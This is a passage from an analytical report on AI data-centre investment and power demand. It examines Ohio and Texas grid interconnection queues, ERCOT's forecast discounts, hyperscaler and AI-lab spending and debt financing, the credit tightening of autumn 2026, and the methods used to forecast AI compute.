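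The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes AEP Ohio's account. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* reports the association's claims that the 30 gigawatts was always a speculative figure for the media, that AEP never used it for planning, and that AEP had not reduced the forecast it gave PJM. The association is challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, and its energy group had signed the technology companies' rival settlement. AEP's documents support the association's claim about planning, because AEP never gave PJM the whole queue. They also show that AEP included 11.1 gigawatts of unsigned load in its 2025 forecast, which is a better measure of its error than the drop from 30 gigawatts.

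The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, thinks the tariff drove real projects away. In its brief *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), Prabhakar argues that developers will go to other states or generate their own power with gas turbines, which can be running in 12 to 18 months, and that households will pay if AEP builds for them anyway. Prabhakar notes that AEP's subsidiary in Indiana has a minimum charge of 80 per cent, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed settlements over projects there. But that charge is only five percentage points lower than Ohio's, which is a small reason to move a data centre, and Indiana's regulators ruled in February 2025, five months before Ohio's. The moratorium is a more plausible reason for leaving. Prabhakar names no project that left, and the brief's estimate that a grid connection takes four to five years comes from a study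 of power stations.

The fall in Ohio's requests does not measure how much herding there was in the queue. If AEP Ohio is right, between 24 and 32 gigawatts of requests lacked firm backing, but these came from developers hedging between states as well as any who applied because their rivals had. If the manufacturers are right, the original figure was not a forecast, so the fall does not measure a forecasting error. If Prabhakar is right, some of the missing projects exist elsewhere, and the country's total fell by less than Ohio's.

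A company can copy its rivals and still sign a 12-year contract, so signatures do not prove independent judgement. A regulator could learn more by matching the owners of requests in Ohio, Indiana and Texas, which would distinguish duplicated projects from abandoned ones. To identify herding, it would also need to know why each company applied.

### The Texas queue

The Texas queue is much larger. It grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026 it had reached 474 gigawatts, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas 2026), a presentation to state senators by the grid operator's chief executive. About 90 per cent of that, or some 427 gigawatts, was for data centres. Electricity demand across Texas peaked that summer at a record of about 91 gigawatts (DiGangi 2026, *ERCOT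 load continues to reach record highs*).

Very little of the ERCOT queue had become working data centres. In its April newsletter, ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 gigawatts of requests, and developers had submitted no studies for 321 gigawatts of that. ERCOT observed 5.9 gigawatts in operation and had approved another 3.2 gigawatts that were not yet running. The amount in operation had grown by about 1.3 gigawatts since the previous July, when it was 4.6, while the queue had grown by hundreds of gigawatts.

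Developers may have been copying each other, but they also had a reason to apply early whatever they thought of AI's prospects. ERCOT studied projects one at a time, so developers benefited from a place near the front of the line. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* describes a system built for 40 to 50 projects. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026) reports 198 requests in the first three months of 2026. Developers who see a line forming may join it to avoid being last, much as depositors do in a bank run. They are reacting to the length of the line and need not have learned anything from it about demand, although their behavior resembles a cascade.

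### ERCOT's discounts

Texas utilities report two kinds of expected load to ERCOT. Contracted load has a signed agreement and a financial commitment. Load reported by officer letter has neither, but a utility executive attests that the project is viable. State law requires ERCOT to accept these letters as reasonable, although *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025* (Lamb and Morris, 2025) states that ERCOT had limited data to check them. The two kinds together implied a peak demand in Texas of 218 gigawatts in 2031.

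ERCOT compared earlier requests with what had happened to them, and made three adjustments in its 2025 forecast:

- It delayed every project by 180 days, the average delay for projects due between 2022 and 2024.
- It cut new data centres to 49.8 per cent of the requested power, because sites due in those years had on average peaked at that share of their requests.
- It cut officer-letter projects to 55.4 per cent, the share of such projects due in 2024 that had started taking power.

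ERCOT's forecast counts 49.8 megawatts for a data centre that requests 100 megawatts under a contract, and 27.6 for one that requests the same amount with only a letter from a company officer. These cuts lowered the forecast 2031 peak from 218 gigawatts to about 150. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the lower forecast in June 2025, though S&P Global reported that one commissioner had sharply questioned ERCOT's arithmetic.

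The discounts may be too small, because ERCOT's 55.4 per cent is a share of projects rather than megawatts. If six projects of 100 megawatts start and four of 1,000 megawatts do not, 60 per cent of projects have started, but they account for only 13 per cent of the power. Early-stage projects tend to be larger. In ERCOT's July 2026 figures, projects without a qualifying study averaged about 870 megawatts, while the most advanced averaged about 430. The discounts may instead be too large, because some sites that had reached only half of their requested power by 2024 were probably still installing equipment, and their eventual use may exceed 49.8 per cent.

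AEP's 85 per cent looks high next to ERCOT's figure. AEP supported its forecasts with evidence that data centres run at load factors above 80 per cent, and sometimes 95, but a load factor compares a site's average use with its own peak. A data centre that contracted for 100 megawatts, peaks at 50 and averages 45 has a load factor of 90 per cent but uses less than half of its contracted capacity. The 85 per cent minimum determines what such a customer pays, but does not guarantee that the customer will use that much.

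### A forecast that ERCOT did not believe

In 2026 the utilities' figures implied that peak electricity demand in Texas would reach 278 gigawatts in 2029 and 368 in 2032. ERCOT had to publish the forecast, but added that it was "not a prediction of what will be built". Under state rules, ERCOT needs the commission's approval to adjust such a forecast, and must support the change with past realisation rates or other credible evidence, as Texas Scorecard reported.

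ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two methods for adjusting the forecast. ERCOT could check which of the computing projects that utilities had listed in 2025, and expected to start by March 2026, had started. Its staff had looked for them in grid measurements, satellite images and queue records. Or ERCOT could use the results of Batch Zero, a new process that studies many large projects together. ERCOT preferred Batch Zero, and the commission agreed on 18 June, although the new figure would not be ready until August.

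Batch Zero sorts requests by how far they have advanced. Projects with completed utility studies count as base load and get all the power they requested. ERCOT studies a second group to see how much power the grid can supply each project each year from 2028 to 2032. The rest must wait for a later batch. In June, ERCOT (2026) expected a little over 100 gigawatts to qualify for the first two groups. By late July, about 205 gigawatts had passed the initial checks. About 65 of those counted as base load, and another 25 might. Another 274 gigawatts had no qualifying study, and ERCOT removed 20 more because their developers had not supplied a technical model of the site.

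The commissioners wanted a forecast based on actual projects, but a real project can use less power than it requested. If ERCOT counts 65 gigawatts of base load in full and those sites peak at 49.8 per cent of their requested power, as earlier ones did, they will need about 32 gigawatts. Combining the two methods would deal with this. Batch Zero would be used to choose the projects, and past use to estimate how much power each will draw.

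### State action against speculative requests

Texas also raised the cost of a place in the queue. Developers in ERCOT's second group must post security of $50,000 a megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. ERCOT planned to ask a sample of developers for evidence such as land agreements, equipment orders and contracts with the companies that would use the site, and to disqualify those who could not produce it. It is also considering yearly batches, partly so that developers feel less pressure to get into any particular one. Yearly batches could reduce the rush more than a deposit would, because the developer in the earlier example, for whom a third application was worth $72 million, would pay the $25 million even if it were nonrefundable.

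In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre request in Texas's interconnection queue. Developers who fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Knowing the owners would help ERCOT find duplicate requests within Texas, but not requests the same developer had made in Ohio. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, and officials said a pause on new data-centre connections could affect the next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

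Forecasters can't learn from an audit when the genuine projects will get power. The consulting firm Ascend Analytics expects more than 80 per cent of new large loads seeking connection in Texas to lack matching power stations by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). A project whose developer has land, customers and money could still be counted as a delivery error if it lacks power.

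### What a request can predict

Delivery errors account for most of the gap between requests and data centres in both states, and forecasters can use the measured rates to correct roughly for them. In doing so, they assume that past conditions will last. ERCOT measured its rates on projects due between 2022 and 2024, when investors were becoming more willing to fund AI. If funding tightens, developers will probably finish a smaller share. After the Railway Mania, companies completed only about half of the miles that Parliament had authorised, although Parliament had examined every line.

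Requests for electricity are weak evidence of demand for AI itself. Ohio's contracts mainly determine who pays if that demand is lower than expected. A data-centre company with empty buildings would still owe AEP Ohio 85 per cent of its contracted charge or the exit fee. The 17.9 gigawatts could therefore be a good forecast of the utility's income even if it is a poor guide to how much compute is running.

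## AI data-centre spending since 2023 and whether investors are herding

Capital spending is better evidence of what companies will build than requests for electricity, which developers can make without much money behind them. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet, exceeded $400 billion in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, projects more than $800 billion for 2026. That would exceed the five companies' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, for the first time. The rest would have to come from savings, lenders or outside investors, so AI capacity would depend more on the judgement of lenders and investors.

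### What companies plan to spend

Forecasts of 2026 spending have risen. Morgan Stanley expected the same companies, excluding Oracle, to spend about $630 billion, according to Reuters' *How Big Tech's $630b AI splurge will fall short*. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that by October the forecast for those four had reached roughly $750 billion. For 2027, MacCarthy cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that data-centre capacity will double. Goldman Sachs expects slower growth in the longer run, with AI capital spending rising about 16 per cent a year, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, according to its model cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026).

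Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for chips and other computing equipment. He expects American developers to finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 after that. The spending would total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032 and average 3.6 per cent of American output. American railway building averaged 2.2 per cent a year from 1870 to 1890, and the Internet and fibre boom about 1.1 per cent, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese account of a Brookings interview with Van Nieuwerburgh. British railway spending reached about 7 per cent of output in 1847, so AI spending would be a record for America but not for the world.

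AI developers rent much of their computing power and commit to payments years in advance. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Chip deals took the total above $600 billion, according to MacCarthy. A securities filing on 2 November disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

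At that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Revenue had grown by 47 per cent in a quarter, and another quarter of such growth would lift it to $100 billion a year. The commitments are therefore less reckless than the 13-year figure suggests. But growth had slowed from 144 per cent the quarter before, and revenue must cover other costs too.

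Anthropic's payments to Google, Microsoft and Amazon will also help pay for data centres that are already in those companies' budgets. Adding the $895 billion to the hyperscalers' capital spending would therefore count many of the same data centres twice.

OpenAI has promised to buy computing from several builders at once. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI. Oracle is building for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI has already revised some of these plans. A blog post, *The AI Data Center Boom Is Starting to Break*, cites a March 2026 Reuters report that OpenAI and Oracle had shelved an expansion in Abilene, Texas, because of financing talks and changes in what OpenAI needed. The companies kept building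 elsewhere, so this may not have reduced the total computing OpenAI has promised to buy.

### Who pays

Hyperscalers sold an average of about $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and about $120 billion in 2025 (Chicago Booth, 2026). They sold more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Mills (2026) writes in Axios that debt already pays for a third of AI capital spending, but that figure comes from a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027.

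Companies can also lease a data centre that another company has borrowed money to build. Meta planned to own Hyperion, a site in Louisiana, but instead formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl and kept 20 per cent. The venture borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion. Meta rents the site through five successive four-year leases. Each time a lease ends, Meta must either renew or pay out on a guarantee of the site's value. Current accounting rules may let Meta leave both obligations off its balance sheet for now.

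The owners' stake in Hyperion is about $3 billion, so a 10 per cent fall in the value of the assets would wipe it out. The venture's income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so it could not pay its lenders in full if income fell by more than 13 per cent. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that companies had issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through structures of this kind, and that banks held about half. He does not call AI a bubble and thinks it too early to say that the whole financial system is at risk, but he worries that nobody can see who would bear the losses.

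Specialist AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, depend more heavily on borrowing. CoreWeave, one of the largest, signs leases of 15 years or more on data centres but rents the capacity to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter periods, according to Parekh's summary of a *New York Times* report. If a customer left after five years, CoreWeave could still owe ten years of rent on a building full of old chips.

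Suppliers also invest in their own customers. Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic, which buys Amazon's chips and cloud services. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that such deals inflate both sides. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of it on that company's cloud, the cloud company can report $8 billion of revenue before any outside customer has paid the developer. If its managers treat that revenue as independent evidence of demand, they will build too much.

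### Are they copying one another?

The best evidence of copying concerns investors in smaller companies. The *Financial Times* reported in October that AI companies rushing to get computing capacity had relied on inexperienced suppliers. Investment had grown without enough checking of whether projects were feasible or could be financed, according to a Korean summary, 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. Lenders are herding if they skip their own checks because other lenders seem satisfied. But they may also skip checks because a competitor is about to take the deal, and the report does not distinguish between these reasons.

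Grogan describes another kind of copying, in which investors in AI developers start from the price the previous investors paid. Anthropic's valuation rose about sixfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. But its revenue rose almost fifteenfold, from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors may have copied one another's prices, but they had a good reason to pay more. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that this financing was collapsing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since then.

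An information cascade is a poor explanation of the hyperscalers' spending. Credible bad news should have ended a cascade, but hyperscalers roughly doubled their spending after two pieces of it in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Later that year analysts at TD Cowen said that Microsoft had abandoned projects totalling up to two gigawatts, which some reports took as a sign of oversupply. Hyperscalers can also see how much computing their own customers use, so they have less need to infer demand from a rival's construction plans.

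Executives herding to protect their reputations could have ignored such news, but no public record shows how many privately doubt their own budgets.

### Fear of losing to rivals

A company that doubts long-run demand for AI may still build data centres if it expects to lose its customers otherwise. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) quotes the view that technology giants had paid for them themselves because they needed to move quickly "for first mover advantage".

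Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch AI models by changing one line of text. The typical leading model lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96 per cent within a year, and about four fifths of the lost share went to rivals' newer models. A model developer that stopped releasing models would soon earn little on OpenRouter, so it has a strong reason to keep buying compute whatever it thinks of the AI market as a whole.

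Economists have a standard way to tell whether such a race leads to too much investment. A company considers only its own profit, part of which it takes from rivals. It ignores the benefit that users get without paying for it. The gain to society is therefore:

developer's profit − profit taken from rivals + benefit users do not pay for

Companies overinvest when a new model takes more profit from rivals than it gives users in benefit beyond what they pay. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken from rivals is only about three quarters as large as that benefit, so developers invest too little. Suppose a better model would earn its developer $5 billion, including $3 billion taken from rivals' profits, and would give users $4 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. Society would gain $6 billion before development costs. If the model costs $5.5 billion to develop, the developer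 won't make it, even though society would be $0.5 billion better off.

The Bank for International Settlements paper on the AI investment race reached the opposite conclusion, using a model where the winner takes most of the revenue. The two studies differ on how much of the benefit goes to users and how much to a dominant company. Zhang and colleagues' estimate takes companies' strategies as given, is based on customers who switch easily, and covers AI models rather than data centres. It is also weak evidence about investors' returns, because users can gain from investment that loses money, as Britain's railway passengers did in the 1840s.

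### Shared good news

Many companies could have decided to build because they saw the same shortage. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has repeatedly said that the company's only constraint is finding more computing. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it was paying extra to get capacity quickly. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in a month in 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in a month two years later. This count includes free services, so it is better evidence of use than of willingness to pay.

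Some of the other good news is weaker evidence of demand. Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data-centre customers in the first quarter of its fiscal year 2027, but those customers are the companies building the data centres, so the sales are not independent evidence that the boom is justified. Consumer spending on AI is more independent. MacCarthy cites an estimate of $40 billion for 2026, more than three times the previous year's figure.

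The research firm Gartner forecasts that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion of related revenue in that time. The comparison understates the return on data centres that open in 2029, because they will earn most of their revenue after 2030, but the revenue must also pay for electricity and staff. Gartner expects more than 80 per cent of neoclouds to stop operating as independent companies by 2030.

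### One company's spending, another's revenue

Suppliers' investments in their customers are too small to explain much of the hyperscalers' spending. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft a reported $13 billion in OpenAI, both over several years, while the five large companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 alone.

Promises to buy computing matter more, because builders borrow against them. Chicago Booth's *The AI infrastructure debt complex* (2026) argues that these commitments work somewhat like credit. They support a company's valuation, which lets it borrow to pay for more infrastructure. When investors begin to doubt the promises, the process runs in reverse. At SB Energy, OpenAI is both a backer and the main source of contracted revenue, so a lender who treats OpenAI's investment and its contract as separate reasons for confidence is relying on the same company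 for both.

Competition neglect may add to the problem. CoreWeave, Oracle and SB Energy all expect large payments from OpenAI. A lender to any of them needs to consider whether OpenAI can pay all three, much as railway investors should have checked how many companies were including the same passengers in their forecasts.

Shared good news and the AI race explain most of the hyperscalers' spending without any copying. Copying and circular finance probably did more to attract money to neoclouds and inexperienced developers, which had less cash and little direct knowledge of demand. No source measures how much each factor contributed.

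### Testing for a bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a paper from May 2026, proposes tests that could narrow this down, but its conclusion comes from reviewing existing evidence. Wang and Chen begin with an asset's fundamental value, the present value of the cash it should earn, and measure how far its price is above that:

residual exuberance = log(price) − log(estimated fundamental value)

A company worth $100 billion by this estimate that sells for $150 billion has a residual of about 0.41. Wang and Chen propose combining these residuals with statistical tests for explosive price growth, measures of hype, and calculations of whether capital spending pays for itself. They acknowledge that a high residual might only mean that the analyst left out a future source of profit.

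They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas. They place the large, profitable infrastructure companies among the better-supported investments. Areas that look like bubbles include private AI developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. Even a completed test would not distinguish herding from a shared response to good news.

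### The credit tightening of autumn 2026

Data centres became harder to finance in autumn 2026. Worldwide AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *Financial Times* figures that Mills cites. A few huge deals can dominate a single month's total, but lenders were also changing their terms. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit, and about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-centre campus in New Mexico began to trade as stressed debt. Oracle had warned of possible power delays there.

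The trouble spread to neoclouds in October. Yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 per cent, and its shares fell by almost a quarter in a week. The *New York Times* reported that bond investors were pricing in a better than 60 per cent chance that the company would miss its obligations. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's moves irrational. Its shares recovered somewhat after Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke up for it. Parekh gives the position of CoreWeave and three other builders, mostly from press reports:

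| Company | Plans or obligations | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $72 billion of liabilities, 51 data centres | Some bonds yielding over 15% |
| SB Energy | $430 billion of contracted revenue | No finished data centre; needs $174 billion; share sale on hold |
| Nscale | Nearly 500,000 advanced chips | About 25,000 running in August |
| Nebius | 5 gigawatts, costing about $250 billion | Perhaps 20% of the money raised |

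Nscale has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic can leave if a large project in West Virginia runs late. A contract like this is weak security for a lender, because a delay would raise the builder's costs and could also lose it the customer.

Projects had physical and political problems too. RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large American data-centre projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and the investment firm Bernstein estimated that only about 35 per cent of the planned American pipeline was credible. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists slow permits and shortages of equipment and labour. More than 1,000 communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure that year, according to the *Financial Times*.

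Deutscher (2026) reported in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* that shares in Oracle and other neoclouds fell alongside CoreWeave's. Some investors may have been copying others who sold, but these companies depend on many of the same customers and lenders, so bad news about one was also real information about the others. The warning in Schmedders (2026), *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, published on 3 December, centres on the shared customer. Chicago Booth points out that an institution may think it is diversified because it owns technology shares, private credit and data-centre debt, although all three depend on demand for AI computing.

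In 2025 the analyst Arun warned that data-centre companies would struggle to refinance their loans. By the summer of 2026 Arun thought the risk had fallen because companies were selling bonds instead, according to PREA Quarterly (2026). If bond sales stay as low as they were in September, the risk will return.

Lenders can pull back without losing faith in AI. A bank that already has many loans to the same few companies may refuse another to limit its exposure, and Mills gives this as the reason banks were retreating. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) also suggests that investors' capacity to take on risk may have reached its limit. If so, a forecaster who extended the growth of early 2026 would be making a continuation error even if demand for AI were as strong as expected.

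### Shortage or glut

MacCarthy accepts that data centres are scarce now but expects companies to build more than customers will pay for, as they did with railways and fibre. MacCarthy thinks the overbuilding is so large that the contraction will hurt the whole economy, and that the American government has no tools to prevent it. Some evidence suggests revenue will be slow to arrive. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need ten or twenty years to redesign their operations around AI.

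Morgan Stanley expects the shortage to grow. It forecasts that builders will bring 51 gigawatts of data centres into service worldwide in 2027, against demand for 56, and 68 gigawatts in 2028, against demand for 86. The 2028 shortage would disappear if demand came in about a fifth below forecast. If demand fell short by a third, as revenue did on the lines built in the Railway Mania, it would be 57 gigawatts, leaving a surplus of 11. Demand could also beat the forecast, as Anthropic's recent growth shows.

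More efficient software could bring a glut closer, much as better lasers did for fibre. St. Amant and colleagues sorted an hour of real requests to AI models by length and ran short and long ones on separate machines, which roughly halved the number of chips needed. Cheaper computing also attracts new uses, and one developer told Van Nieuwerburgh that the queue of uses was "12 miles long". But the developer sells data centres, and uses that are waiting for cheaper computing may not bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of today's chips.

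Parekh expects companies to build the planned data centres more slowly and finance them more carefully, and argues that pausing construction while demand grows only postpones the shortage. Delays would worsen the shortage Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2028, but they would also give demand more time to grow before the last data centres open, which would reduce the glut MacCarthy warns of.

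## How AI compute forecasts are made and how they have fared

Whether Morgan Stanley's shortage or MacCarthy's glut occurs depends on how much AI capacity builders finish in the next few years. Forecasters estimate this by adding up the capacity developers have announced or requested, by extending a past growth rate, or by working out how much the suppliers of chips, power equipment and buildings can deliver. Investors' beliefs affect all three methods to different degrees, so copying among investors distorts some forecasts much more than others.

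### Adding up announcements and power requests

Developers announce what they hope to build and think they can finance. A forecast that adds up these announcements therefore directly reflects investors' beliefs, including any that investors adopted from one another. It also counts a project twice if its developer has applied to two utilities.

Utilities' demand forecasts can change quickly. In 2022 American utilities expected peak demand to grow by 24 gigawatts over five years. By 2025 they expected growth of 166 gigawatts, 90 of them from data centres, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group. But Georgia Power's expected large loads dropped by 6 gigawatts between the second and third quarters of 2025 because projects left its pipeline, the consultancy E3 (2025) reports. Grid Strategies compared the utilities' forecasts with those of market analysts in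 its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) and judged the data-centre part about 25 gigawatts too high, which would leave about 65 of the 90.

A forecaster can also discount the announced total by the share of past projects that survived. In Ohio, assuming the queue was 38 gigawatts, developers paid for studies of 34 per cent of the power they had requested and signed contracts for 15 per cent. If developers across the country announced 100 gigawatts, the forecaster would expect 34 gigawatts at the first rate or 15 at the second.

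Those rates may be far too low for the whole country, because a project that leaves Ohio's queue may go ahead in Indiana. If the 100 gigawatts contained no duplicate projects, a discount based on one state's queue, which does include duplicates, would remove too much. The 15 per cent also leaves out the contracts that AEP Ohio signed before its tariff. If the 38 gigawatts did not include those contracts, counting them would raise the signed share to about 36 per cent. Few utilities demand 12-year commitments, so the same developers might have signed for more power elsewhere.

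The rates could also be too high. If the contracted sites peaked at about half the power they requested, as earlier sites in Texas did, 15 gigawatts of contracts would produce a peak load of about 7.5 gigawatts. Ohio's developers also signed before lenders tightened credit in autumn 2026.

### Extending a past trend

Epoch AI estimates the world's AI compute largely from chipmakers' financial reports. The compute sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further during this period, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Epoch thinks the apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

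A forecaster who extended 2023's sixfold annual growth would have expected quarterly sales to grow 88-fold in the two and a half years to mid-2026 (6^2.5). They grew about 2.5-fold a year, or about tenfold in total, so the forecast would have been nine times too high. The error would have come from measuring the trend in an unusual year, not from a problem in the industry.

Estimating growth over a longer period helps, but the forecast still depends on which period is chosen. Epoch AI has also estimated that total available AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023. Over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 390, and 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies it by about 98.

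A forecast's accuracy also depends on the unit it uses. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, total compute measured in FLOP grew 2.6-fold, but the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Running agents depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic, and newer chips improved faster in memory and links. A forecaster who predicted FLOP perfectly and assumed that agent capacity would grow at the same rate would have underestimated agent capacity by 43 per cent.

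Forecasts that extend past trends in compute reflect investors' beliefs, because investors paid for the past growth. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much new compute was installed in 2025 as in 2024. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that spending by the largest buyers grew 1.7-fold that year, from $241 billion to $416 billion. The remaining factor of about 1.6 must have come from cheaper computing, a larger share of budgets going to chips, and purchases by other companies. If hyperscalers held their spending flat and only this remaining growth continued, compute sales would grow about fourfold in three years, compared with nearly 20-fold at the 2025 rate.

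In the 1970s, planners for the Washington Public Power Supply System assumed electricity demand would follow its historic trend and began building five nuclear plants. The mid-decade energy shocks broke that trend, and the agency completed only one plant. Some customers are still paying for the reactors that never ran, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

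Growth can also slow because suppliers run out of capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the annual growth of AI compute will fall from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If growth fell in equal yearly steps from 2026, compute would increase about 11-fold in five years, compared with more than 50-fold if annual growth stayed at 2.2-fold.

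### Counting what suppliers can deliver

A forecaster can estimate how much compute developers could physically get, rather than how much they say they want. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The factories that make the processors had spare capacity, so a forecaster who counted only those factories would have overestimated the maximum supply.

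Satellite images and building permits provide another check on forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses them to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation, so images taken today can show much of what will open next year. They show little about what will open in 2030, and a finished building may still lack chips or power.

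The most ambitious check of this kind on American power forecasts is London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), which the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned. The consultancy asked whether the world could make enough AI chips to fill the data centres that American utilities and grid operators were predicting. It worked in four steps:

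1. It added up forecasts for regions with 77 per cent of the country's electricity use, taking the low case where there was one. Data-centre demand rose from just under 9 gigawatts in 2024 to 65 in 2030, an increase of about 57.
2. It estimated the power needed for each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, at about 1,500 watts in 2025, rising to 1,750 in 2030.
3. It divided the extra demand by the power per chip and found that the forecasts needed about 5.8 million new chips a year.
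4. It took the 3.85 million data-centre chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023 and assumed that output would grow by an average of 10.7 per cent a year, to 7.9 million in 2030.

On these assumptions, all the AI chips made in the world from 2025 to 2030 would use 63 gigawatts, and American data centres would need 90 per cent of that. London Economics called this unrealistic because the United States buys slightly less than half of the world's chips. If it bought half, the American increase would be about 31 gigawatts.

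But later evidence undermines the chip count. London Economics chose high industry forecasts for its growth rate to be generous to the utilities, but those forecasts covered all or large parts of the chip industry, and AI chips grew much faster. The 10.7 per cent path implies about 5.6 million chips for the whole of 2026, or 1.4 million a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. London Economics had left TPUs out of its starting figure. Morgan Stanley forecasts 51 gigawatts for 2027 alone, which is most of the 63 gigawatts London Economics allowed for six years.

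The American share was probably too low as well. By Epoch's count of customs records, about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At that share, even the original 63 gigawatts would have supported 45 gigawatts of growth in America, much closer to the 57 in the utilities' forecasts. Those forecasts may still prove too high because of duplicate requests or a lack of power equipment, both of which London Economics also documents, but a shortage of chips no longer looks like a reason to think so.

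Investors' confidence affects supply-based forecasts least over a year or two, because nobody can quickly build a packaging plant or a turbine factory. Over five years supply can grow, because suppliers expand when customers commit to buying, and customers commit when they are confident. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, some of them to secure equipment and energy. If manufacturers build factories to meet such orders, supply forecasts for 2030 will partly reflect investors' optimism.

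### Wall Street's forecasts of capital spending

Analysts have underestimated hyperscalers' spending three years running. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average forecast implied growth of about 20 per cent, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). The table's forecasts for those two years apply that 20 per cent to Vanguard's figure for the previous year's spending. The 2026 forecast is the consensus Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025, which may cover a slightly different group of companies from Vanguard's figures.

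| Year | Forecast at the start of the year ($ billion) | Spending ($ billion) | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 185 | 241 | 23% |
| 2025 | 289 | 416 | 31% |
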